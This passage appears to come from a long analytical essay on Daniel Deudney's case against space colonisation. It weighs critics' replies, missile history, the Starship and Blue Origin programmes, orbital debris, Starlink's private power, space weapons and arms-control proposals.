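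He also responds to each of the threats Deudney describes. He argues that plentiful resources and fragile habitats would discourage war, though he concedes that nobody can say whether settlement would make war more or less likely overall. He considers forecasts about treaties centuries from now too uncertain to justify giving up a refuge. He says a hostile new species from the outer solar system would take years to arrive, and people would see it coming. He also says people could have objected to flint arrowheads because of their unknown dangers. That comparison overlooks the scale of the threat, since nobody could have exterminated humanity with arrowheads.

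Globus complains that Deudney never quantifies anything, but Globus's own comparison contains no probabilities either. Let *p* be the chance, over some period, of a disaster that would kill everyone on Earth, *s* the chance that a colony would survive it, and *q* the extra chance of extinction that colonies bring. Colonies make humanity safer only if *ps > q*. For example, if *p* is 1 percent and a colony would survive half of such disasters, colonies make humanity safer only if they add less than half a percentage point to the chance of extinction. Globus gives reasons to think that *ps* is more than zero, and Deudney gives reasons to think that *q* is, but neither shows which is larger.

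Artificial intelligence could affect both the risks that colonies add and the protection they offer. Cody_Fenwick reports Deudney's view that Earth could not stop distant colonies from building dangerous AI, but faults him for writing little about AI or digital people (minds that would run on computers). Globus thinks distance would help contain dangerous AI, because even a superintelligence might have difficulty crossing the vacuum between settlements. But radio signals cross it easily, so it would be a poor barrier against software.

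### When a refuge becomes a rival

Until a colony can survive without Earth, *s* is close to zero for any disaster that permanently cuts off help from Earth. Musk expects to reach self-sufficiency in 40 to 100 years. Skran (2024), in *Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, thinks it will take centuries and that humanity's chances of survival will "materially improve" only then. He campaigns for settlement, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the delay. Roy adds that settlements would probably need occasional fresh supplies of plants, animals and microbes from Earth. If so, they could survive a temporary collapse on Earth but perhaps not the permanent loss of its living things.

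Self-sufficiency would also make a colony a more dangerous rival. While Mars depends on Earth for medicines and machine parts, Earth can win a dispute by withholding supply ships, and a Martian government that destroyed Earth would doom its own people. Neither restraint would apply to a city that could survive the loss of Earth. A colony that fully insured humanity against that loss, as Musk wants, would therefore also pose much of the danger that worries Deudney.

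Independence does not give anyone a motive for war, though, and Skran expects distance to make the rapid destruction of all life less likely. A dependent colony could still be dangerous, since it might learn to move asteroids long before it could make its own medicines. Bezos can accept dependence more easily because he does not offer his colonies as a refuge. Colonists who trade with Earth every day and visit relatives there would have a lot to lose by attacking it.

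### Crawford's federal world government

Crawford agrees with Deudney about the dangers more than most defenders of settlement do. He writes that if nobody can restrain the colonies, then over the next few centuries somebody is almost certainly more likely to aim a large asteroid at Earth than a natural one big enough to destroy civilisation is to hit it. He wants the colonies to join a federation that would begin as a federal world government on Earth. As an earlier step, he suggests strengthening the United Nations' oversight of space, perhaps through a UN space agency.

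Crawford points out that Deudney has favoured a world government of this kind. It would need considerable power to deal with dangers on Earth, so people will have to find a way to keep it from becoming a tyranny whether or not anyone lives on Mars. Institutions that worked on Earth could then extend to the colonies, just as, in Crawford's comparison, the US federal system includes Hawaii despite its distance from the mainland.

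The self-sufficiency of colonies is a stronger reason than Deudney's British Empire analogy to reject a federation of worlds as impractical. A Mars colony that could feed and arm itself could also secede, and Earth would then have to let it go or fight the kind of war that Crawford wants the federation to prevent. Crawford expects world government to develop over the next century or so, alongside activity in space. If it came late, his own argument would favour delaying the colonies.

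### How far ahead to look

The reviewer for The New Atlantis asks how distant a danger should influence policy now, whether 10,000 years away, 1,000, 250, or ten. English colonists in America took about 150 years to rebel, and the reviewer would double or triple that figure for Mars because it is so much harder to settle. The question is equally hard for Musk, because the extinction event he warns about has no date.

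The same reviewer finds Deudney too deterministic because he predicts conflict as if people could not devise new laws in the centuries before it. Deudney must think people can learn, since otherwise there would be little reason to wait several centuries before expanding. But if people can learn while they wait, they might also learn while settling space slowly. Deudney could answer that mistakes on Earth would not leave behind an armed colony that nobody could remove.

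In *The nutshell kings*, the astronomer Ćirković (2022) attacks the idea of delaying space settlement. He does not name Deudney, but one of his main targets is the philosopher Phil Torres. In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, Torres says that Deudney's then unpublished book inspired his own case against colonisation. Ćirković complains that nobody can say how long a delay would be enough, and compares postponing settlement with postponing action on climate change. By his own account, the comparison holds only insofar as settlement lowers the risk of extinction, which Deudney denies.

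Skran makes a more careful case for hurrying. Humanity may have only a limited time in which it can settle space. If that time is very short, humanity will die out whatever people do, and if it is very long, slow progress is enough, so hurrying saves humanity only in the cases in between. This argument is sound for the outcomes in Skran's table, but the table omits the possibility that a settlement itself causes the extinction.

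Milligan thinks both camps expect too much of space. He distinguishes treating it as a "special domain" that leads to utopia or disaster from treating it as a "normal domain" where familiar problems continue in harder conditions. His main example of the pessimistic special view is Deudney's book, and his example of the normal view is Brian Green's textbook *Space Ethics*, which treats asteroids used as weapons as a new version of an old problem. Milligan prefers Green's approach, mainly because he doubts that anyone can predict the outcome of a process as complex as space expansion.

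He also suggests that the danger from asteroids might be a "bottleneck". The technology for aiming an asteroid also helps people deflect one, so the risk could rise for a time and then fall, as he thinks the risk of nuclear war did after the worst of the Cold War. The length of the bottleneck matters a great deal, because a danger with a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year has about a 5 percent chance of doing so in 50 years and a 63 percent chance in 1,000. Milligan says the level of risk and the length of the peak are unclear, and even 5 percent would be a very large risk to take for a city on Mars.

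## The record so far: missiles, satellites and private launch companies

Deudney's claim about the space age so far is easier to check than his forecast of war between worlds, since people still live only on Earth. He writes that the most important effect of space activity has been "to increase the risk of nuclear war" (*Dark Skies*, p. 373, quoted by Milligan). He thinks space advocates overlook this because they leave ballistic missiles out of the history of spaceflight. In the book's abstract, Deudney calls outer space a "corridor for long-range bombardment".

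A long-range ballistic missile climbs to about 1,200 kilometres, three times as high as the International Space Station, and reaches another continent in about 30 minutes. A bomber takes hours, and its commanders can call it back. When missiles seem to be on the way, leaders have only minutes to decide whether the warning is genuine, and they may launch their own missiles in response to a false alarm.

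### Do missiles count as space technology?

The New Republic's *The Tragedy of the New Space Race* recounts how Sputnik, the first satellite, reached orbit in 1957 on the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and how the missile worried American officials as much as the satellite did.

Globus replies in The Space Review that the American space programme used these missiles only for its first launchers, and that civilian spaceflight contributed little to the missiles. He writes that blaming space settlement for missiles is "a little like attributing tank warfare to the automotive industry". He counts only weapons based in space as space weapons. Bowen makes the same point by comparing missiles to arrows, which fly through the air but which nobody calls air weapons.

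Both men are objecting to a label, though, and Deudney could call missiles something else without changing his claim about nuclear war. A more important objection is that the missiles would probably exist even if nobody had wanted to explore space. The Soviet government paid for the R-7 to deliver a hydrogen bomb, and launching Sputnik was an extra use for it. Deudney can answer that spaceflight enthusiasts, including von Braun, did much of the early work on large rockets.

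Globus also argues that commerce now dominates space. He puts the whole space economy at $383.5 billion in 2017, compared with about $19.6 billion for NASA. But NASA is one country's civilian agency, so the comparison leaves out military budgets. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, because a satellite television company can earn billions without affecting the chance of war as a few hundred missiles would.

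Bowen's better objection is that satellites also make nuclear war less likely. Early-warning satellites can detect a launch within minutes, so a government has less reason to fear a surprise attack and strike first. Other satellites let each side count the other's missile silos, which helps both check compliance with treaties. Bowen adds that states have other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. He concludes that space technology is neither stabilising nor destabilising by nature, and that Deudney overstates the harm.

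In Issues in Science and Technology, Perkovich argues that Deudney also underrates nuclear deterrence, which may have reduced conflict between major powers. But he supports Deudney in reporting a Pentagon official's warning that the most likely trigger for a nuclear war is a conventional war in which the United States and China attack each other's satellites. If satellites make deterrence more stable, as Bowen says, losing them suddenly is dangerous.

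So it is uncertain whether space technology has raised the risk of nuclear war overall. Cody_Fenwick asks what purpose the missile argument serves, and guesses that Deudney wants readers to expect space projects to turn out badly. If the argument fails, that expectation loses its main support, and the case against colonies has to rely on Deudney's geopolitical theory. Governments built these missiles decades before SpaceX or Blue Origin existed, so the argument has little bearing on either company even if it succeeds. SpaceX's Falcon 9 would also make a poor missile, because crews have to fill it with very cold propellant shortly before launch, whereas a missile has to stand ready for years.

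### How far the two plans have come

In 2020 Musk wanted 1,000 Starships within ten years. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. SpaceX had planned a flight of about ten hours that would release 26 Starlink satellites (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX pushes next Starship launch back to Sept. 28*). The ship delivered the satellites, but SpaceX ended the flight early for safety (Scripps News, 2026, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*). Two weeks later, Jones wrote that Starship still had "major capabilities to demonstrate" before it could fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars (2026, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*).

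Musk has meanwhile changed his destination from Mars to the Moon. In 2024 he expected people on Mars within ten years and perhaps a city in 20. Early in 2026, according to Wismayer's Noema essay *The Mars Delusion*, he posted that the priority was "securing the future of civilization" and that "the Moon is faster". The satirical In These Times column *If We're Paying for Rockets to the Moon* notes that Musk had called the Moon a distraction only a year earlier. He now promises a "self-growing city" there, and the column also mentions lunar data centres and a launch site for AI satellites.

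A city on the Moon would be worse insurance than one on Mars. The trip to the Moon takes about three days, so a traveller could bring a new disease from Earth before showing symptoms, whereas symptoms would probably appear during a six-month voyage to Mars. Zubrin, who called the change of plan "the biggest mistake of his life", told Wismayer that the Moon lacks the carbon and hydrogen that settlers need. He exaggerates, since there is ice near the lunar poles, but a lunar city would probably depend on Earth for longer than one on Mars.

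For Deudney, the change lowers some risks, because people three days away are less likely to drift into a separate culture or species and Earth could more easily restrain them. But an armed settlement so close to Earth would alarm governments sooner, and he expects that kind of alarm to undermine treaties.

Bezos's company, Blue Origin, has moved more slowly than SpaceX. Bezos flew to the edge of space in July 2021. Damage's *China Hawks in Space* reports that Blue Origin launched its large New Glenn rocket and recovered the first stage on 13 November 2025, almost a decade after SpaceX began reusing rockets. In These Times adds that Bezos has suspended the space tourism business to concentrate on a lunar lander, and that NASA is paying billions of dollars towards both companies' landers.

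Nobody has begun building an O'Neill colony. Launch prices have fallen from roughly $54,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to under $3,000 on Falcon 9, according to The Space Review's *Space has a billionaire problem, but it also has a billionaire solution*. Musk hopes Starship will bring the price below $100. Even at $100, lifting a million tonnes from Earth would cost $100 billion, so a builder would still want material from the Moon.

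The slow progress is evidence against Musk's timetable. It neither supports nor undermines Deudney's prediction, which is about what happens after colonies have grown.

### Crowded orbits

Deudney's worries about the space near Earth are different, because companies and armies have been active there. Perkovich quotes him calling this region "the utility room of our crowded planetary apartment building".

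Orbit is now far more crowded than when Deudney was writing. The economist Salter (2026), in *The tragedy of the orbital commons*, counts about 15,900 working satellites, up from 1,400 ten years ago. About 11,000 of them, or 69 percent, belong to Starlink. Lewis (2025), in *Space is the new frontier of geopolitics*, reports that Amazon, Bezos's other company, launched the first 27 satellites of a rival network in April 2025.

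Collision risk can grow faster than the number of satellites. Among *n* satellites there are *n(n − 1)/2* pairs that could collide, so 11 times as many satellites make more than 120 times as many pairs. The actual risk has grown less, because satellites fly at different heights and operators steer them apart. But to steer safely, operators need to know what the others will do, and Perkovich notes that there are no universally accepted traffic rules.

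The lack of rules led to a diplomatic dispute in December 2021, when China accused SpaceX of flying two Starlink satellites unacceptably close to the Chinese space station that July and October. How a private company steered its satellites had become an issue between governments, as one would expect from Deudney's theory, but it did not lead to violence.

Militaries have done more than companies to fill these orbits with debris. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007, and Salter reports that about 2,300 of the fragments are still in orbit, nearly a fifth of all catalogued debris. In November 2021 Russia blew up a satellite 485 kilometres up, and the space station's crew sheltered in their capsules for two hours. A 10-gram fragment striking at 10 kilometres per second has as much energy as a one-tonne car at 114 kilometres per hour.

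The worst outcome is a chain reaction called the Kessler syndrome, in which collisions create debris that causes more collisions until whole bands of orbit are unusable. Those orbits would stay unusable until air drag cleared the debris, which takes days below 200 kilometres but centuries at 800 kilometres.

### One owner's network in other people's wars

Starlink also gives Musk the kind of power that worries Deudney in space settlements, where a few people would control what everyone else needs. During protests in Iran in January 2026, Musk waived Starlink's fees and reopened inactive accounts so that Iranians could get online. A month later he cut off terminals that Russian forces were using against Ukraine. The Space Review reports an estimate that this reduced Russia's offensive capacity by 50 percent, but does not say who made the estimate.

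Many people would approve of both decisions, but he could have made the opposite ones, and no voter or parliament could have overruled him directly. The same article describes this as close to "sovereign-level power", but argues that cheaper launches will spread access to space, as falling prices did with computers. Cheap launches have already helped universities and African space agencies fly small satellites, but a university with one small satellite can't compete with Starlink. Amazon might become a competitor, but the market would then be divided between two billionaires.

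The comparison with Starlink shows that a private owner will use his power to cut off a service his customers can live without. It doesn't show how he would use the power to cut off air on Mars, which could kill his customers.

Both companies also work for the American military. In April 2025 the US Space Force awarded SpaceX launches worth about $5.9 billion and Blue Origin launches worth about $2.4 billion, in contracts that run to 2029. Neither man's plan for settlers includes weapons, but the distinction between habitat expansionism and military expansionism is weaker when the military helps pay for the rockets.

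### Weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026, Troy Meink, the US Secretary of the Air Force, said that the United States "has on-orbit space control weapons". According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026), no American government had previously acknowledged having such weapons. Meink did not describe them. Salter quotes a Space Force reference to "kinetic and non-kinetic means", which covers striking a satellite and disabling it by jamming or hacking.

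The weapons are legal under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as long as those in orbit are not nuclear. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in space, and Russia then vetoed a UN resolution that reaffirmed the treaty. Experts consulted for *US military has 'on-orbit' space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals* (Novelly, 2026) said that the American announcement of on-orbit weapons might lead China and Russia to act more openly too.

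In a passage quoted by Law & Liberty, Deudney wrote that Chinese and Russian moves, together with President Trump's new Space Force, were "likely to further accelerate space weapon deployment". This was a good forecast but a fairly safe one, since all three governments were already moving in that direction. It also concerns governments on Earth, so it supports his warning about military expansionism but offers little support for his warning about colonies.

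Private networks may still have made the competition more dangerous. The head of the Space Force, General Douglas Schiess, said that the new weapons can defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks", which the Arms Control Association takes to mean that the weapons might disable satellites that help an enemy's army. Russia could apply the same reasoning to Starlink, which Ukraine's army uses. An attacker could not realistically shoot down 11,000 satellites one at a time, so it would look for a weapon that disables many at once, such as a nuclear bomb detonated in orbit.

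### What Deudney has said since 2020

Others have continued to apply the book to Musk and Bezos. A week after Bezos's flight, World Politics Review's *Colonizing Space Is Not the Solution to Our Problems on Earth* (2021) cited *Dark Skies* and, in the columnist's own words, called Bezos, Branson and Musk "the modern avatars of Icarus".

Deudney discussed the subject on Novara Media's *The New Space Race Is an Arms Race* in November 2024, a month after SpaceX caught a returning rocket. In its introduction to the programme, Novara describes Musk as the "avatar for this new era of space expansion".

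Wismayer's Noema essay discusses Deudney at length and quotes new remarks by him about Mars colonies and the people who promote them, though the remarks do not name SpaceX or Blue Origin. Deudney compares the promoters' programmes to "a real estate promotional scheme" and repeats his warning about tyranny on Mars, where he says "any one person can bring the whole thing down". The New Republic's essay opens with the military history that Deudney stresses and attacks the "space utopia" of libertarian billionaires, but does not mention him there.

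### Giving up colonies

Deudney would give up colonies and large structures in orbit, dismantle all ballistic missiles that carry nuclear weapons, ban orbiting weapons that attack satellites, and strengthen the Outer Space Treaty. On pages 373 and 374 he adds that no single government or corporation should be able to divert asteroids. NASA's DART mission, which SpaceX launched, has already shown that a single government can do this.

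Deudney can take some encouragement from the record of arms control. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each country's inspectors monitored the other. But the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026. In 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and 155 countries voted at the UN for all countries to do the same, but China and Russia voted against it. Deudney told Wismayer that even the Outer Space Treaty could not get through the US Senate now. This is a serious problem for his remedy, which requires a stronger treaty.

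Perkovich thinks arms control is necessary but not the only thing that has restrained the major powers, and calls Deudney "half right" about it. In Bayesian Investor, McCluskey doubts that arms control is stable or effective, and says Deudney gives little reason to think his policies would work better than his opponents'. McCluskey has more faith in the forces that may have made war rarer, such as growing wealth and populations with fewer young men, though he admits that the evidence doesn't allow a stronger conclusion. He also thinks colonisation should wait a few decades, so for now he and Deudney differ more in their reasons than in their recommendations.

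Milligan objects that there is no political path to relinquishment. He wishes that people had given up nuclear weapons before they became normal, but can't see how they could have done it, and says that even a tenfold increase in the danger would not create a path. This seems too pessimistic. The 1987 treaty got rid of a whole class of missiles for a time, and space colonies should be easier to give up because nobody has one yet. Making the decision last is harder. The treaty survived for 32 years, whereas Deudney wants a delay of several centuries.

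Milligan also thinks relinquishment would have greater drawbacks than Deudney acknowledges. Scientists came to understand the greenhouse effect on Earth partly by studying Venus, and Milligan expects research on other planets to be weaker without large installations in space to support it.

Cody_Fenwick argues that keeping humanity on Earth would require some "coercive apparatus", and that anyone who believes colonies threaten extinction could use that belief to justify extreme oppression. Deudney ought to take this objection especially seriously because he makes the same complaint about space enthusiasts, whose goals are so grand that they might excuse any means.

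How much coercion a ban on space colonies would take depends on the technology. Musk's city needs about 10,000 flights of very large rockets, which nobody could hide, so inspectors at a few launch sites could enforce a ban without policing ordinary people. Enforcement would become harder if launches became as cheap as Musk hopes and many more groups could afford them. Inspectors also could not do much about a powerful country that refused to comply. If China or the United States decided to build a colony, other countries would have to accept it or threaten war, which the ban is meant to prevent.

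Wismayer also interviewed Kelly Weinersmith, an ecologist and co-author of *A City on Mars*, who suggests a slower alternative she calls "wait-and-go-big". An international station on the Moon would host long biological and technical trials before anyone tried a similar outpost on Mars. She would be content with a settlement at the end of this, but she is not optimistic that governments and companies will be so patient.

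The Australian philosopher Ben Bramble would restrict space activity more than Deudney would. In *Lunacy* (2026) he writes that for now all new space activities "should be purely scientific ones, run collaboratively by governments". Reviewing the book, Foust (2026) replies that this is as unrealistic as putting a million people on Mars in 25 years, and that it would probably rule out communication and navigation satellites. Because Bramble refers only to new activities, he might allow existing satellites, but they wear out, and he would have to say whether a replacement counts as new. Deudney avoids this difficulty because he would keep satellites that serve people on Earth.

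They also differ about asteroids. Bramble wants humanity to mature before it develops any way to deflect them, because someone might misuse the technology. Foust answers, much as Globus does, that a megalomaniac would be better off with nuclear weapons. Deudney shares Bramble's fear but would build the defence anyway and put it under joint control. Perkovich hopes such a project could calm the rivalry between states. Bowen doubts that cooperation in space has that effect. American and Soviet crews met in orbit in 1975 because relations on the ground had already improved, and American cooperation with China in space collapsed after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. If he is right, the United States, China and Russia would have to get on better before they could run an asteroid defence together.
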